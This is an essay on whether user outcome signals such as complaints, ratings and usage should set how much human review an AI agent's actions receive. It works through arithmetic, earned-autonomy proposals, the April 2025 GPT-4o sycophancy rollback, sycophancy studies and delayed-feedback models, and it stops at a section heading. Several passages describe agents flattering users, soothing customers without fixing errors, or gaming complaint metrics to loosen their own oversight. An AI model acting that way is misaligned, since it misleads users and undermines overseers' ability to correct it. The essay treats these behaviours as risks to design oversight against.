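# Using user outcomes to decide how much human review an AI agent gets

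## How outcome signals could set the rate of human review

An AI *agent* is an AI system that takes actions for users or an organisation, such as issuing refunds or changing code. Organisations often have people check some of this work. The *review rate* is the share of an agent's cases that a person checks before the action takes effect. One proposal is to base this rate on results, with less review while users seem well served and more when complaints or cancellations go up. The question is whether organisations should let results that users experience later decide how closely people watch an agent now.

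The proposal relies on *outcome signals*, which are measures of what happened to users afterwards, such as complaints, repeat contacts, ratings or cancellations. Each signal has a *lag*, the time between the agent's action and the signal's arrival. A star rating may come within minutes and a cancelled subscription after months. A signal is *gameable* if it can improve when the thing it is used to measure does not. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that users in trials had liked but that turned out to flatter them. The *oversight rule* is the written rule for raising or lowering the review rate based on this evidence.

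Review here means checking an action before the agent takes it. If the agent sends a refund on Monday and someone reads the case on Friday, that is an audit. An audit can find errors and measure how common they are, but only after they have affected the user. Developers combine review and audits in various ways. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how people build agent systems, describes agents that pause for approval before each consequential action, agents that act and then show a person the results before continuing, and agents that run alone until a warning sign, such as an irreversible step or low confidence, makes them stop and ask.

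A review rate of 10% also sets only how many cases people read, not which ones, and the choice of cases can matter a great deal. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, where the agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. An oversight policy then accepted some verdicts and sent others to a clinician. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet the same 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. The amount of review an agent needs therefore depends on its accuracy and also largely on whether the organisation can pick out the wrong answers and send those to a person. Outcome signals are of limited help in picking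 them out, since a complaint arrives after the case has closed. They can show which types of case went badly in the past, but their main use in the proposal is to set the rate.

### A support agent with 10,000 cases a week

In an invented example, a company's support agent handles 10,000 cases a week, and 0.5% of them, or 50, contain a *harmful error*. This is a mistake that leaves a user worse off, whether or not the user notices. The share may rise to 1.5%, or 150 a week, perhaps because the company has switched to a different model. Reviewers see cases before the agent's action takes effect and catch 80% of the harmful errors in the cases they review. Uncaught errors lead 30% of the affected users to complain, while 1% of all other users complain about slow replies or a policy they dislike. All complaints arrive six weeks later.

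Suppose the company reviews a randomly chosen share r of N cases, and a share p of all cases contain harmful errors. The expected number of errors that reach users is U = N × p × (1 − 0.8r), and the expected number of complaints is 0.3U + 0.01(N − U).

| Review rate | Errors reaching users per week, at 0.5% | Complaints about that week | Errors reaching users per week, at 1.5% | Complaints about that week |
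|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 115 | 150 | 144 |
| 10% | 46 | 113 | 138 | 140 |
| 50% | 30 | 109 | 90 | 126 |
| 100% | 10 | 103 | 30 | 109 |

Reviewers miss a fifth of errors, so ten a week get through even under full review. Complaints change much less than harm does. At a 10% review rate, tripling the errors raises complaints by less than a quarter, because about 100 of the complaints come from users who were not affected by a harmful error.

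The proposal would put this company into a loop:

1. The agent works through the week's cases and settles on an action for each.
2. Reviewers check some of those actions, correct the errors they notice and let the rest go ahead.
3. Users experience the results, and some end up worse off.
4. Six weeks later the complaints arrive and the company counts them.
5. The oversight rule converts the count into a new review rate for the cases that come next.

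By the time step 5 happens, the agent has handled some 60,000 further cases under the old rate. The table also shows a second problem with the loop, which is that complaints reflect the combined performance of the agent and its reviewers. An agent with the ordinary error rate under 50% review lets through 30 errors a week, as does an agent with three times that error rate under full review. Both produce about 109 complaints, so a rule based on complaints alone would assign them the same review rate. If that rate were 10%, the worse agent would let through 138 errors a week instead of 30. Judging the agent by complaints therefore requires correcting for the review rate in force when it acted.

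### Why tie review to results at all

One reason to use outcome signals to set the rate of review is that reviewers' time is scarce. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, assumes a large organisation where reviewers were already short of time before agents began to produce code changes. More review is also not always safer. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that excessive oversight reduces the efficiency that made delegation attractive, and that review quality can fall when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. The example's 80% catch rate is therefore generous for a team that reads everything. Reading half the cases at that rate stops 40% of all errors. If reading every case pushed the catch rate below 40%, the company would stop fewer errors than if it read half the cases at 80%.

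A fixed rate also doesn't account for reviews becoming more useful as the agent's error rate rises. At an error rate of 0.5%, reviewers in the example read 250 cases for each error they catch, compared with about 83 at 1.5%. The same hour of work therefore protects three times as many users once the agent has deteriorated. An organisation that never changes the rate does too much review when the agent is performing well and too little when it is performing badly.

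None of this yet favours user metrics over other evidence. Chatrath and colleagues look for the cheapest oversight policy that meets a reliability target on cases with known answers, freeze it, and test it on held-back cases. This gives a defensible starting rate, but it cannot by itself show what happens when customers start asking about something new or the company rewrites its refund policy. Outcome signals come from live use, potentially cover every case, and in most companies are already stored in a database. I expect managers use them more because the data is already available than because of any argument for them.

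An organisation can also change the review rate without changing the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and tasks with the agent, while a consultant gives feedback on work that the agent plans and carries out. An approver is consulted only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential, and an observer can read the logs and press an emergency stop. The paper describes one agent, with the same model and tools, at all five levels to show that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. The support agent at a 10% review rate falls between the approver and observer levels, because a person approves a tenth of its cases and at most watches the rest. Since the level is a choice, a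 capable agent should not automatically get a higher one, and someone has to specify what evidence would justify raising it.

### Earned autonomy in guidance and in practice

The usual proposal is to loosen an agent's approval requirements as it demonstrates good performance. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls this graduated authority, under which agents with little trust face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while agents with a good reputation work with minimal intervention, which reduces monitoring. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies abroad, similarly recommends increasing an agent's independence step by step and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand its scope or roll back its autonomy. Some designs automate part of the decision. *Soei* (2026), for example, demotes a coding agent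 when production evidence pushes a metric past a threshold.

It is much less clear how user outcomes should enter such a decision. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, propose four trust levels. At "shadow" the agent only drafts, and at "assist" a person approves every draft. At "autonomous-sampled" the agent acts and a person spot-checks a sample (an audit in the sense used above), and at "full" it acts freely and is audited later. The levels attach to skills, so a sales agent may qualify leads on its own while a person still handles every contract it drafts. An automatic controller may lower a level after a severe regression, but only a human may raise one. Larsen and Moghaddam write that how outcomes should otherwise move a skill's level "is open". Theirs is a position paper without deployment data, so the parts they do specify are also untested.

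In the meantime, people are loosening review without any written rule. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Part of the change may be people adjusting a default setting they dislike.

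These figures don't support tying review to user metrics. A programmer who uses Claude Code reviews the work and also suffers from a bad result, and a failed test may turn up within minutes. In the support company, a reviewer approves the refund, a customer bears the error, and the complaint comes six weeks later. The approval figures also don't show that the users who loosened review were right to do so. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is the closest thing to outcome evidence in the study, but Claude itself classified the sessions as successes or failures, and coding is unusually easy to check.

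### Where the loop can break

The company may choose the wrong signal. A user who receives too small a refund and never works out the correct amount is harmed by the error but will not complain. In the example, 70% of users affected by an uncaught error stay silent, so the company cannot tell their cases from good ones by counting complaints.

Even a reliable signal may come too late. Jarmak notes that organisations count delayed failures as successes unless they link each outcome to the original action, however long the outcome takes to appear. If a record treats the absence of a complaint as a good result, the support agent's most recent six weeks will always appear free of failures.

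There may also be too little data. Nine unmodified approvals out of ten and ninety out of a hundred are both 90%, as Jarmak notes, but the smaller sample gives a much less precise estimate. The problem is worst for rare and serious failures. At 10,000 cases a week, an error that affects one case in a million would appear about once in two years, which is too rarely to guide a weekly review rate. For actions that can fail this way, Jarmak concludes that an agent cannot earn wider autonomy from its local record if the deployment cannot plausibly gather enough observations, even when every outcome so far has been clean.

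*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) observes that where human approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy says. Review records may not reveal this, because a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) acknowledges this ambiguity in its own promotion rule. Outcome signals could in principle expose the problem, since more errors would reach users and complaints would rise. But raising the review rate in response would give more cases to the same tired reviewers. To respond sensibly, the company has to know whether the agent or the reviewers have become worse, and the complaint count doesn't distinguish between the two.

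Finally, the agent can influence the evidence. A support agent talks to the same people whose complaints the company counts, so it can soothe a customer without fixing the mistake or make the complaints form hard to find. It can do this without a hidden plan if its training has rewarded conversations that end without a complaint. Feng and colleagues raise a related worry about approval, that a misaligned agent could exploit disengaged users to gain more autonomy. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. A company can follow that advice by having its staff write the rule, but the agent can still affect its own oversight if the rule depends on a number the agent can change.

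## Which user metrics say anything about harm

An outcome signal can help set the review rate only if it changes when more harmful errors reach users. Let h be the share of harmed users who produce the signal, for instance by complaining, and b the share of all other users who produce it. With N cases a week and U errors reaching users, as in the earlier formula for complaints, the expected count is bN + (h − b)U. The expected count would be bN even if the agent never made a mistake, and each error that reaches a user adds h − b to it.

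For complaints at the support company, h is 30% and b is 1%, so 100 more errors produce about 29 more complaints. If h and b were equal, the number of complaints would stay the same no matter how many errors the agent made. If h were smaller than b, complaints would fall as errors rose, and the company would cut review just when users needed it. Studies of chatbot ratings suggest this can happen with some kinds of harm.

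A complaint is also much stronger evidence than the lack of one. At a 10% review rate and the ordinary error rate, about 14 of the week's 113 complaints come from harmed users. A case with a complaint therefore has roughly a 12% chance of containing a harmful error, compared with 0.46% for all cases, which gives the company a good reason to look at it again. For a case without a complaint, the chance is only slightly lower than average, at 0.33%.

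### Seven candidate signals

The lags below are rough and vary from product to product.

| Signal | Lag | Who supplies it | Harms it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage time | None | All users, through logs | Struggles with the agent, compulsive use | A long session can mean value, difficulty or habit |
| Return visits | Days to weeks | All users, through logs | Harm that drives people away | People with no alternative come back anyway |
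| Ratings | Minutes | The users who choose to rate | Rudeness, visible mistakes, unanswered questions | Users also reward agreement and flattery |
| Repeat contacts | Days to weeks | Users who still have a problem | Fixes that visibly failed | Some users give up, and others return about something new |
| Complaints | Weeks (six in the example) | Users who notice a problem and make the effort | Losses the user has noticed | Many complaints concern policy or slow replies |
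| Reversals | Days to months | Staff or users who undo the agent's action | Errors that someone has confirmed | Staff may give way out of goodwill, and few users appeal |
| Later regret | Weeks to months | Users whom the company asks | Choices that seemed good at the time | Users forget, ignore the survey or never discover the harm |

Logs cover every user, but the company has to guess what the behaviour means. It can count a user's second chat as a return visit, which suggests loyalty, or as a repeat contact, which suggests the first chat didn't solve the problem. Complaints and reversals are easier to interpret because a person has stated that something went wrong, but they come only from people who noticed the problem and had the time and confidence to pursue it.

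Reversals deserve more attention than they usually get, because they can be very rare in cases without an uncaught harmful error. Suppose staff reverse the agent's action in 10% of cases with such an error and in 0.05% of other cases. If the agent's error rate triples while 10% of cases are reviewed, reversals rise from about ten a week to about 19, while complaints rise by less than a quarter. Reversals occur in only a third as many of the error cases as complaints do, but they increase more sharply because so few other cases lead to a reversal. However, a count of ten varies a good deal by chance.

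If a customer never notices that a refund is too small, the error won't show up in complaints or in any of the other six signals. Suppose the customer receives $40 instead of $60 after a short chat, gives five stars, and shops there again. Nobody reverses the payment, and a survey three months later finds no regret. More user metrics would not help, because they all depend on the customer noticing the error.

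### Usage time and return visits

A company that treats long sessions as a sign of satisfaction assumes that people do what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this assumption can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. It compares such a platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips. The guests may want more, or they may hope the host will put the bowl somewhere else. An empty salad bowl would be a clearer sign that they want more.

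In their model, a user goes through a stream of items such as videos. The user's thoughtful side gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability q. The impulsive side takes the next item with probability p, whether or not the thoughtful side is finished. Each item also takes time that would have been worth W to the user elsewhere. On average, the user wants 1/(1 − q) items but consumes 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p). The net benefit, as the thoughtful side judges it, is v/(1 − q) minus W times the number consumed.

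With v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the user wants ten items, consumes 11 and gets a net benefit of 9. Suppose a platform change lengthens the average session to 19 items. If the content has become more worthwhile, so that the user wants 18 items, the benefit rises to 17. If the content has only become harder to put down, with p at 0.9, the user still wants ten items and the benefit falls to 1. Session length is the same in both cases. At p = 0.92 the benefit is negative and the user's thoughtful side stops visiting, so usage can climb steadily until the user quits.

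Return visits help here, because a user's thoughtful side decides whether to come back. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing session length with the number of users, since longer sessions among fewer users are a warning sign. They also suggest checking whether changes that raise engagement raise or lower survey scores, and asking users how much time they had wanted to spend. These checks take little effort, but they come from a theoretical model of media feeds, and customers rarely keep chatting with a support agent because they find it hard to stop.

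The more common problem in support work is that the same behaviour can have opposite causes. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for AI overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. In ordinary search, a user who spends more than 30 seconds on a page has probably found it useful. When there is an AI overview, the same behaviour may mean that the overview left the question unanswered, or that it interested the user enough to read further.

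Wang and colleagues collected users' own five-point satisfaction scores for 554 queries in a laboratory study and 6,589 queries on a commercial search engine. They had a language model interpret each click or pause in context before predicting the score, which worked better than the existing methods they compared it with. A support company could do something similar with its chat logs. This would give it a better estimate of satisfaction, but it would not help detect harm in cases like the $40 refund, where the customer is satisfied.

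Outside the laboratory, what people engage with differs from what they say they want, though by less than critics of social media often suggest. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order without being told which list they came from.

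The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Participants still liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall (by 0.06), but they valued the ranked political tweets less (by 0.18). A company that looked only at the overall average would have concluded that the ranking served its users and missed that it did not for political tweets.

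When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what each participant said they wanted to see, anger and partisanship fell. Hostility also fell, but almost entirely because participants saw fewer tweets attacking their own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. User signals of any kind are poor evidence of harm to people other than the user. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's US users, and the re-ranking could draw on only about twenty tweets per person.

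Experiments that pay people to stop using a service test more directly whether engagement reflects welfare. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked 2,844 Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election, then paid a random subset to do it. Those who left reported higher well-being, and their Facebook use remained lower long after the experiment ended. One drawback was that they knew less about the news.

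After people had stayed off Facebook, the payment they wanted for staying away fell by 14%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*. They seem to have overestimated what Facebook was worth to them, so heavy use overstated its value. The effects on mood are small, though. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues compared people who left for six weeks before the 2020 election with people who left for one. Relative to the shorter break, the longer one improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. High usage is therefore weak evidence of either benefit or harm.

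### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings seem more informative than usage data because users state an opinion. In April 2025, OpenAI relied on ratings and other user metrics when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

The update combined several changes meant to better use user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward in training, so the ratings shaped the model as well as measuring it. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

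Before release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, safety tests and hands-on sessions in which experienced staff talked to the model. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, choices between pairs of answers and usage with those of other users. The automated evaluations generally looked good and the A/B test users seemed to like the model, but some of the experienced staff reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

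OpenAI put the positive signals from users ahead of the testers' impressions and launched the new model, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout started on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

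In this case, OpenAI put user metrics ahead of human review, although it was deciding on a release and not a review rate. The testers' evidence was weaker than a short summary of the case suggests. Several testers worried about tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. No evaluation in the release process measured it either. A manager would have found it hard to delay a product over a vague feeling when every number looked good. If the testers had worked from a list of specific harms that included flattery, they might have had a finding to report.

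User feedback also helped after the launch. OpenAI lists it among the signals it monitored over the weekend before deciding to reverse the update. Large-scale use may have exposed what the small trial did not, or users may have needed time to notice the flattery. OpenAI has since said it will block launches when qualitative evidence points to behaviour problems, even if A/B tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

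### Ratings and harms that users do not notice

A larger study suggests that good ratings go together with certain kinds of harm more generally, not just in one bad release. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Anthropic's assistant Claude might leave people with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. They call this disempowerment potential. A doctor has this potential too, because a patient depends on the doctor's account of the illness, but whether it leads to harm depends on what the doctor does.

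The main dataset contained 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's. The most common severe type was potential for false beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, such as those where Claude confirmed a user's belief in a persecution plot. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those on software.

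To study ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs up than rated conversations overall. This held for false beliefs, moral judgements and delegated decisions.

Conversations with signs that harm had occurred are more informative than those with only the potential for harm. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. Conversations with regretted actions like these were rated well below the baseline. Other users had adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of it. Their conversations were still rated above the baseline, so more conversations like them would raise the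 product's approval score. If thumbs down is the signal, h is larger than b for regretted actions and smaller than b for adopted false beliefs.

The low ratings for regretted actions are partly a result of how the classifier identified them. It often relied on the user expressing regret, and people who write that they regret following advice will tend to rate it badly. The group also leaves out users who regretted a message but never returned to say so. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Even so, the difference between the two groups fits the simple explanation that people give lower ratings when they notice a harm.

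The mix of people who leave ratings can change as well. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations over the year, but they could not tell why. Better models may make fewer obvious mistakes. Fewer people would then leave a rating because of a mistake, and other conversations would make up a larger share of the sample. Similarly, if a support company fixes a bug that annoyed customers, its average rating can rise even if the agent's refund errors have not changed.

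Experiments can show what happens to similar people who get different kinds of AI, which conversation records cannot. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. In the longest, 1,364 people were randomly assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that easy agreement could do harm.

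Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful than the other two throughout the three weeks, and they felt better after talking to it. But those who used it were less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with others, and their general emotional well-being didn't differ. The difference in satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory measure, so it may not hold up. A company that collected only a rating after each session would not have seen it.

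In another of the five studies, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. When people choose a product for how the conversation feels, their continued use is poor evidence about the quality of its answers.

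Accuracy can even lower ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four different sets of instructions. One version had no special instructions, an "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two sycophantic versions were mildly or strongly agreeable. They first tested how often each version's final answer was correct after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. They then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version.

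| Version | Correct after pressure |
|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

The objective version scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without special instructions. Ratings did not differ significantly between the version without special instructions and the strongly sycophantic one, although the sycophantic one gave in to almost every wrong argument. A company that switched between these two versions might see no change in its satisfaction score.

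Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and ratings in separate tasks, so their participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. The instructions also changed the tone, and people may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement. In a second study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably. Higher ratings did not go with better work there. Naveed and Fain also cite experiments where sycophantic AI did affect outcomes. In one, people became less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict, and in another, novices found it harder to correct their misconceptions in a technical task.

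### The case for listening to users

Companies should still pay attention to ratings, because low ones often mark failures. OpenAI wrote in its account of the GPT-4o episode that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The regretted messages in the Claude data also received poor ratings. In the support example, harmed customers are thirty times as likely to complain as others. A sudden rise in complaints or thumbs-down ratings is worth investigating, even though a fall proves little.

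Users also penalise obvious flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants judged AI responses that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. Their ratings of trust and competence were higher for neutral or mildly affirming responses than for critical ones, but fell when the AI became openly sycophantic. Ratings can therefore help a company detect crude flattery, but they are less likely to reveal an agent that is moderately agreeable and wrong, which is also harder to spot in other ways.

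There is also a moral objection to discounting customers' ratings: a company that does so puts its own view of their welfare ahead of theirs, and it has an incentive to decide that unhappy customers are mistaken. Expert reviewers also have their own tastes, and one who marks down a warm conversation may simply prefer a colder one. Sharma and colleagues accept that high approval could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, and they do not treat deference as harmful in itself. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the preferences of a person's thoughtful side as that person's real ones. That assumption is reasonable, but someone who enjoyed an idle evening of videos might reject it.

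The paternalism objection is strongest where people disagree about values and much weaker where the user lacks a fact. The customer who received $40 would agree it was an error after seeing the correct amount, so a reviewer who fixes it acts on the customer's own standards. Someone who asks a chatbot for comfort and gets it may not agree that anything went wrong, even after hearing the expert's reasons. False beliefs fall in between, since most users in the Claude data who had acted on one still believed it afterward. Paternalism is therefore a minor worry for support work, where reviewers mostly check amounts, rules and promises, but a serious one for an agent that gives relationship advice.

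Responding to a bad metric with more review also restricts users less than other responses would. A customer whose refund waits for a reviewer loses some time but can still make all the same choices. The company should still listen when customers complain about the wait.

### Testing a signal before using it

To test whether a signal belongs in the oversight rule, a company needs to compare expert judgements of a random sample of cases with what the users did in those cases. The sample has to be random because the cases users complained about don't show how many harmed users stayed silent.

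The company should draw the sample from closed cases in which the agent's action took effect as planned, because customers don't experience or complain about errors that a reviewer has already corrected. The cases also need to be old enough for the signal to have arrived, which means at least six weeks for complaints. A company that cannot wait may use an early signal in place of a late one, but it needs to test that substitute separately.

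Experts then read each case without knowing whether the customer complained. They need a written list of harms to look for and information that the customer lacked, such as the correct refund. They record whether the agent made a harmful error and, if so, what type. The company adds the user data only after this review, and then estimates h and b for each type of harm. If the experts find errors that are still harming customers, the company should correct them.

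The company should make the same estimates for different groups of users. Suppose customers who write in a second language complain about 10% of harmful errors instead of 30%, with the same 1% background rate. A hundred more harmful errors among them would add nine complaints instead of 29. If the company looked only at total complaints, it would respond about three times as strongly to a problem among fluent customers as to an equally large one among second-language customers.

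This test requires reading many cases. At a 10% review rate, 20,000 cases contain about 92 errors that reached users. Experts who catch 80% of them would find about 74, of which about 22 led to a complaint. The estimate of h would then be 30%, plus or minus about ten percentage points. If the errors were split evenly among four groups of customers, each group would have about 18, and the margin for each would be around 21 points. Reviewers at a 10% rate read 1,000 cases a week, so the test would take up twenty weeks of their time. The company can reduce the reading by auditing every case with a complaint and only a sample of the cases without one, as long as it weights the results to match their actual proportions.

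Experts also miss errors, possibly the same subtle ones that customers miss. Suppose 100 errors reach users, 30 users complain, and the experts find 80 of the errors, including all 30 with complaints. The company would then estimate h, the share of errors that lead to complaints, at 37.5% instead of 30%, and overestimate how informative complaints are. The company should also repeat the test when it changes the model, gains a new group of customers or makes the complaint form easier to find, because these changes make earlier estimates out of date.

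A reasonable standard is to use a signal only for the types of harm and groups of users where h is clearly larger than b. Complaints would probably meet this standard for refunds that never arrive, because customers notice missing money. They could easily fail it for refunds that are slightly too small. If they do, the company has no user metric for small refund errors and has to look for them by reading cases.

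## Allowing for outcomes that arrive late

A signal can pass this test and still be six weeks out of date. Yesterday's cases have no complaints yet, and most of last year's still have none, but a typical database stores both in the same way. Statisticians call yesterday's cases *censored*, meaning that observation stopped before the result could appear.

On the day a case closes, the lack of a complaint is no evidence that the case was free of harmful errors. Even after the full six weeks, it is only weak evidence, because most harmed customers never complain.

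### Errors that reach users during the lag

Suppose the company reviews 5% of cases and the agent's error rate rises overnight from 0.5% to 1.5%. Reviewers now catch six of the 150 errors each week, and the other 144 reach users. The first complaints about these cases arrive six weeks later, by which time 864 errors have reached users, 576 more than in six normal weeks. Until then, the company receives its usual 114 complaints a week, because they concern cases from before the change.

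With a lag of T weeks, T × N × p × (1 − 0.8r) errors reach users before the first complaint, in the notation used earlier. More review reduces this number slowly, to 540 at a 50% review rate and 180 at 100%. Halving the lag to three weeks would cut it from 864 to 432. To get the same reduction from review alone, the company would have to review 65% of cases. It is often cheaper to hear from customers sooner, for example by asking them a week after a refund whether the amount was right, though this works only for errors they can recognise by then.

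### Estimating how many complaints are still to come

Online advertisers met this problem early, because many of them pay only when someone who clicked on an ad goes on to buy something. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, dealt with purchases that came up to a month after the ad by adding a second model to predict the delay. A user who has not bought anything counts as a "no" once the predicted delay has passed, and as unknown before then.

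*Display advertising* (Safari, Altman and Loughin, 2017) sets out the model's mathematics, which can be applied to complaints. Let *p* now be the probability that a case ever leads to a complaint. Among cases that do, let *h*(*d*) be the probability density of a delay of *d* weeks, and *H*(*a*) the share of complaints that have arrived by the time a case is *a* weeks old. The fitting procedure maximises the likelihood, to which each case contributes a factor. A case with a complaint after *d* weeks contributes *p* × *h*(*d*), and a case that is *a* weeks old with no complaint contributes 1 − *p* × *H*(*a*). When a case without a complaint is new, *H*(*a*) is close to zero, so its factor is close to 1 whatever *p* is, and the case barely affects the estimate. Once all complaints have had time to arrive, the factor is 1 − *p*, the same as for a definite "no".

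Chapelle's model also assumes that a purchase is final, that no purchase comes after a fixed window, and that the probability p stays the same over time. The last assumption is a problem for a company that is trying to detect a change in p. The company can instead give each week's cases their own p and use one delay curve for all of them, but then it has to assume that the delays stay the same.

Dividing the complaints received so far by H(a) corrects a weekly total. The formula of Safari and colleagues reduces to this when no recorded features distinguish the cases. In general, their method first fits an ordinary model that treats every "not yet" as a "no", which makes the estimates too low, and then corrects them using the delay curve. They propose it because Chapelle's full model is slow to fit, and advertisers have to update their estimates constantly.

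The company can estimate H from its records, but only from cases older than the whole window. Any complaint about a two-week-old case took less than two weeks to arrive, so a sample that includes recent cases contains too many quick complaints. The estimate of H would then be too high, and the corrected figures would be too low.

In the running example, all complaints arrive after exactly six weeks. Real delays vary, so suppose instead that complaints arrive at different times over the six weeks, and that the agent's error rate tripled three weeks ago. The table shows what the company can expect at a 5% review rate. The last column gives one standard deviation of the corrected count.

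| Weeks since the cases closed | Share of complaints that has arrived | Complaints so far | Corrected count | Chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 114 | 114 | ±11 |
| 5 | 90% | 103 | 114 | ±11 |
| 4 | 75% | 85 | 114 | ±12 |
| 3 | 55% | 78 | 142 | ±16 |
| 2 | 30% | 43 | 142 | ±22 |
| 1 | 10% | 14 | 142 | ±38 |

A manager who plotted the uncorrected numbers would see complaints fall from 114 to 14 while the agent was getting worse. The correction reverses the trend but also magnifies chance variation, so the newest week's estimate of 142 plus or minus 38 is compatible with no change. Combining weeks reduces this variation. The three most recent weeks produced about 135 complaints from 30,000 cases, which are equivalent to 9,500 fully observed cases (10,000 × (0.55 + 0.30 + 0.10)). That gives 142 complaints per 10,000 cases, plus or minus 12. Three unfinished weeks therefore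 provide almost as much information as one finished week, and the company has it three weeks sooner.

The correction depends heavily on the shape of the delay curve. Chapelle used an exponential curve, under which complaints come fastest at the start and then tail off. In *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, Yoshikawa and Imai (2018) estimate the curve from the data without assuming a shape, because real delays are often periodic and differ between cases. On real advertising data, their model predicted purchases better than the exponential version. Refund complaints could easily be periodic, since many customers check the amount only when their monthly card statement arrives. An exponential curve with a three-week average would imply that 28% of complaints arrive in the first week. If the true share is 10%, as in the table, the correction would turn the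 newest week's 14 complaints into 50 instead of 142, and the company would conclude that the agent had improved.

### When harmed customers complain later than others

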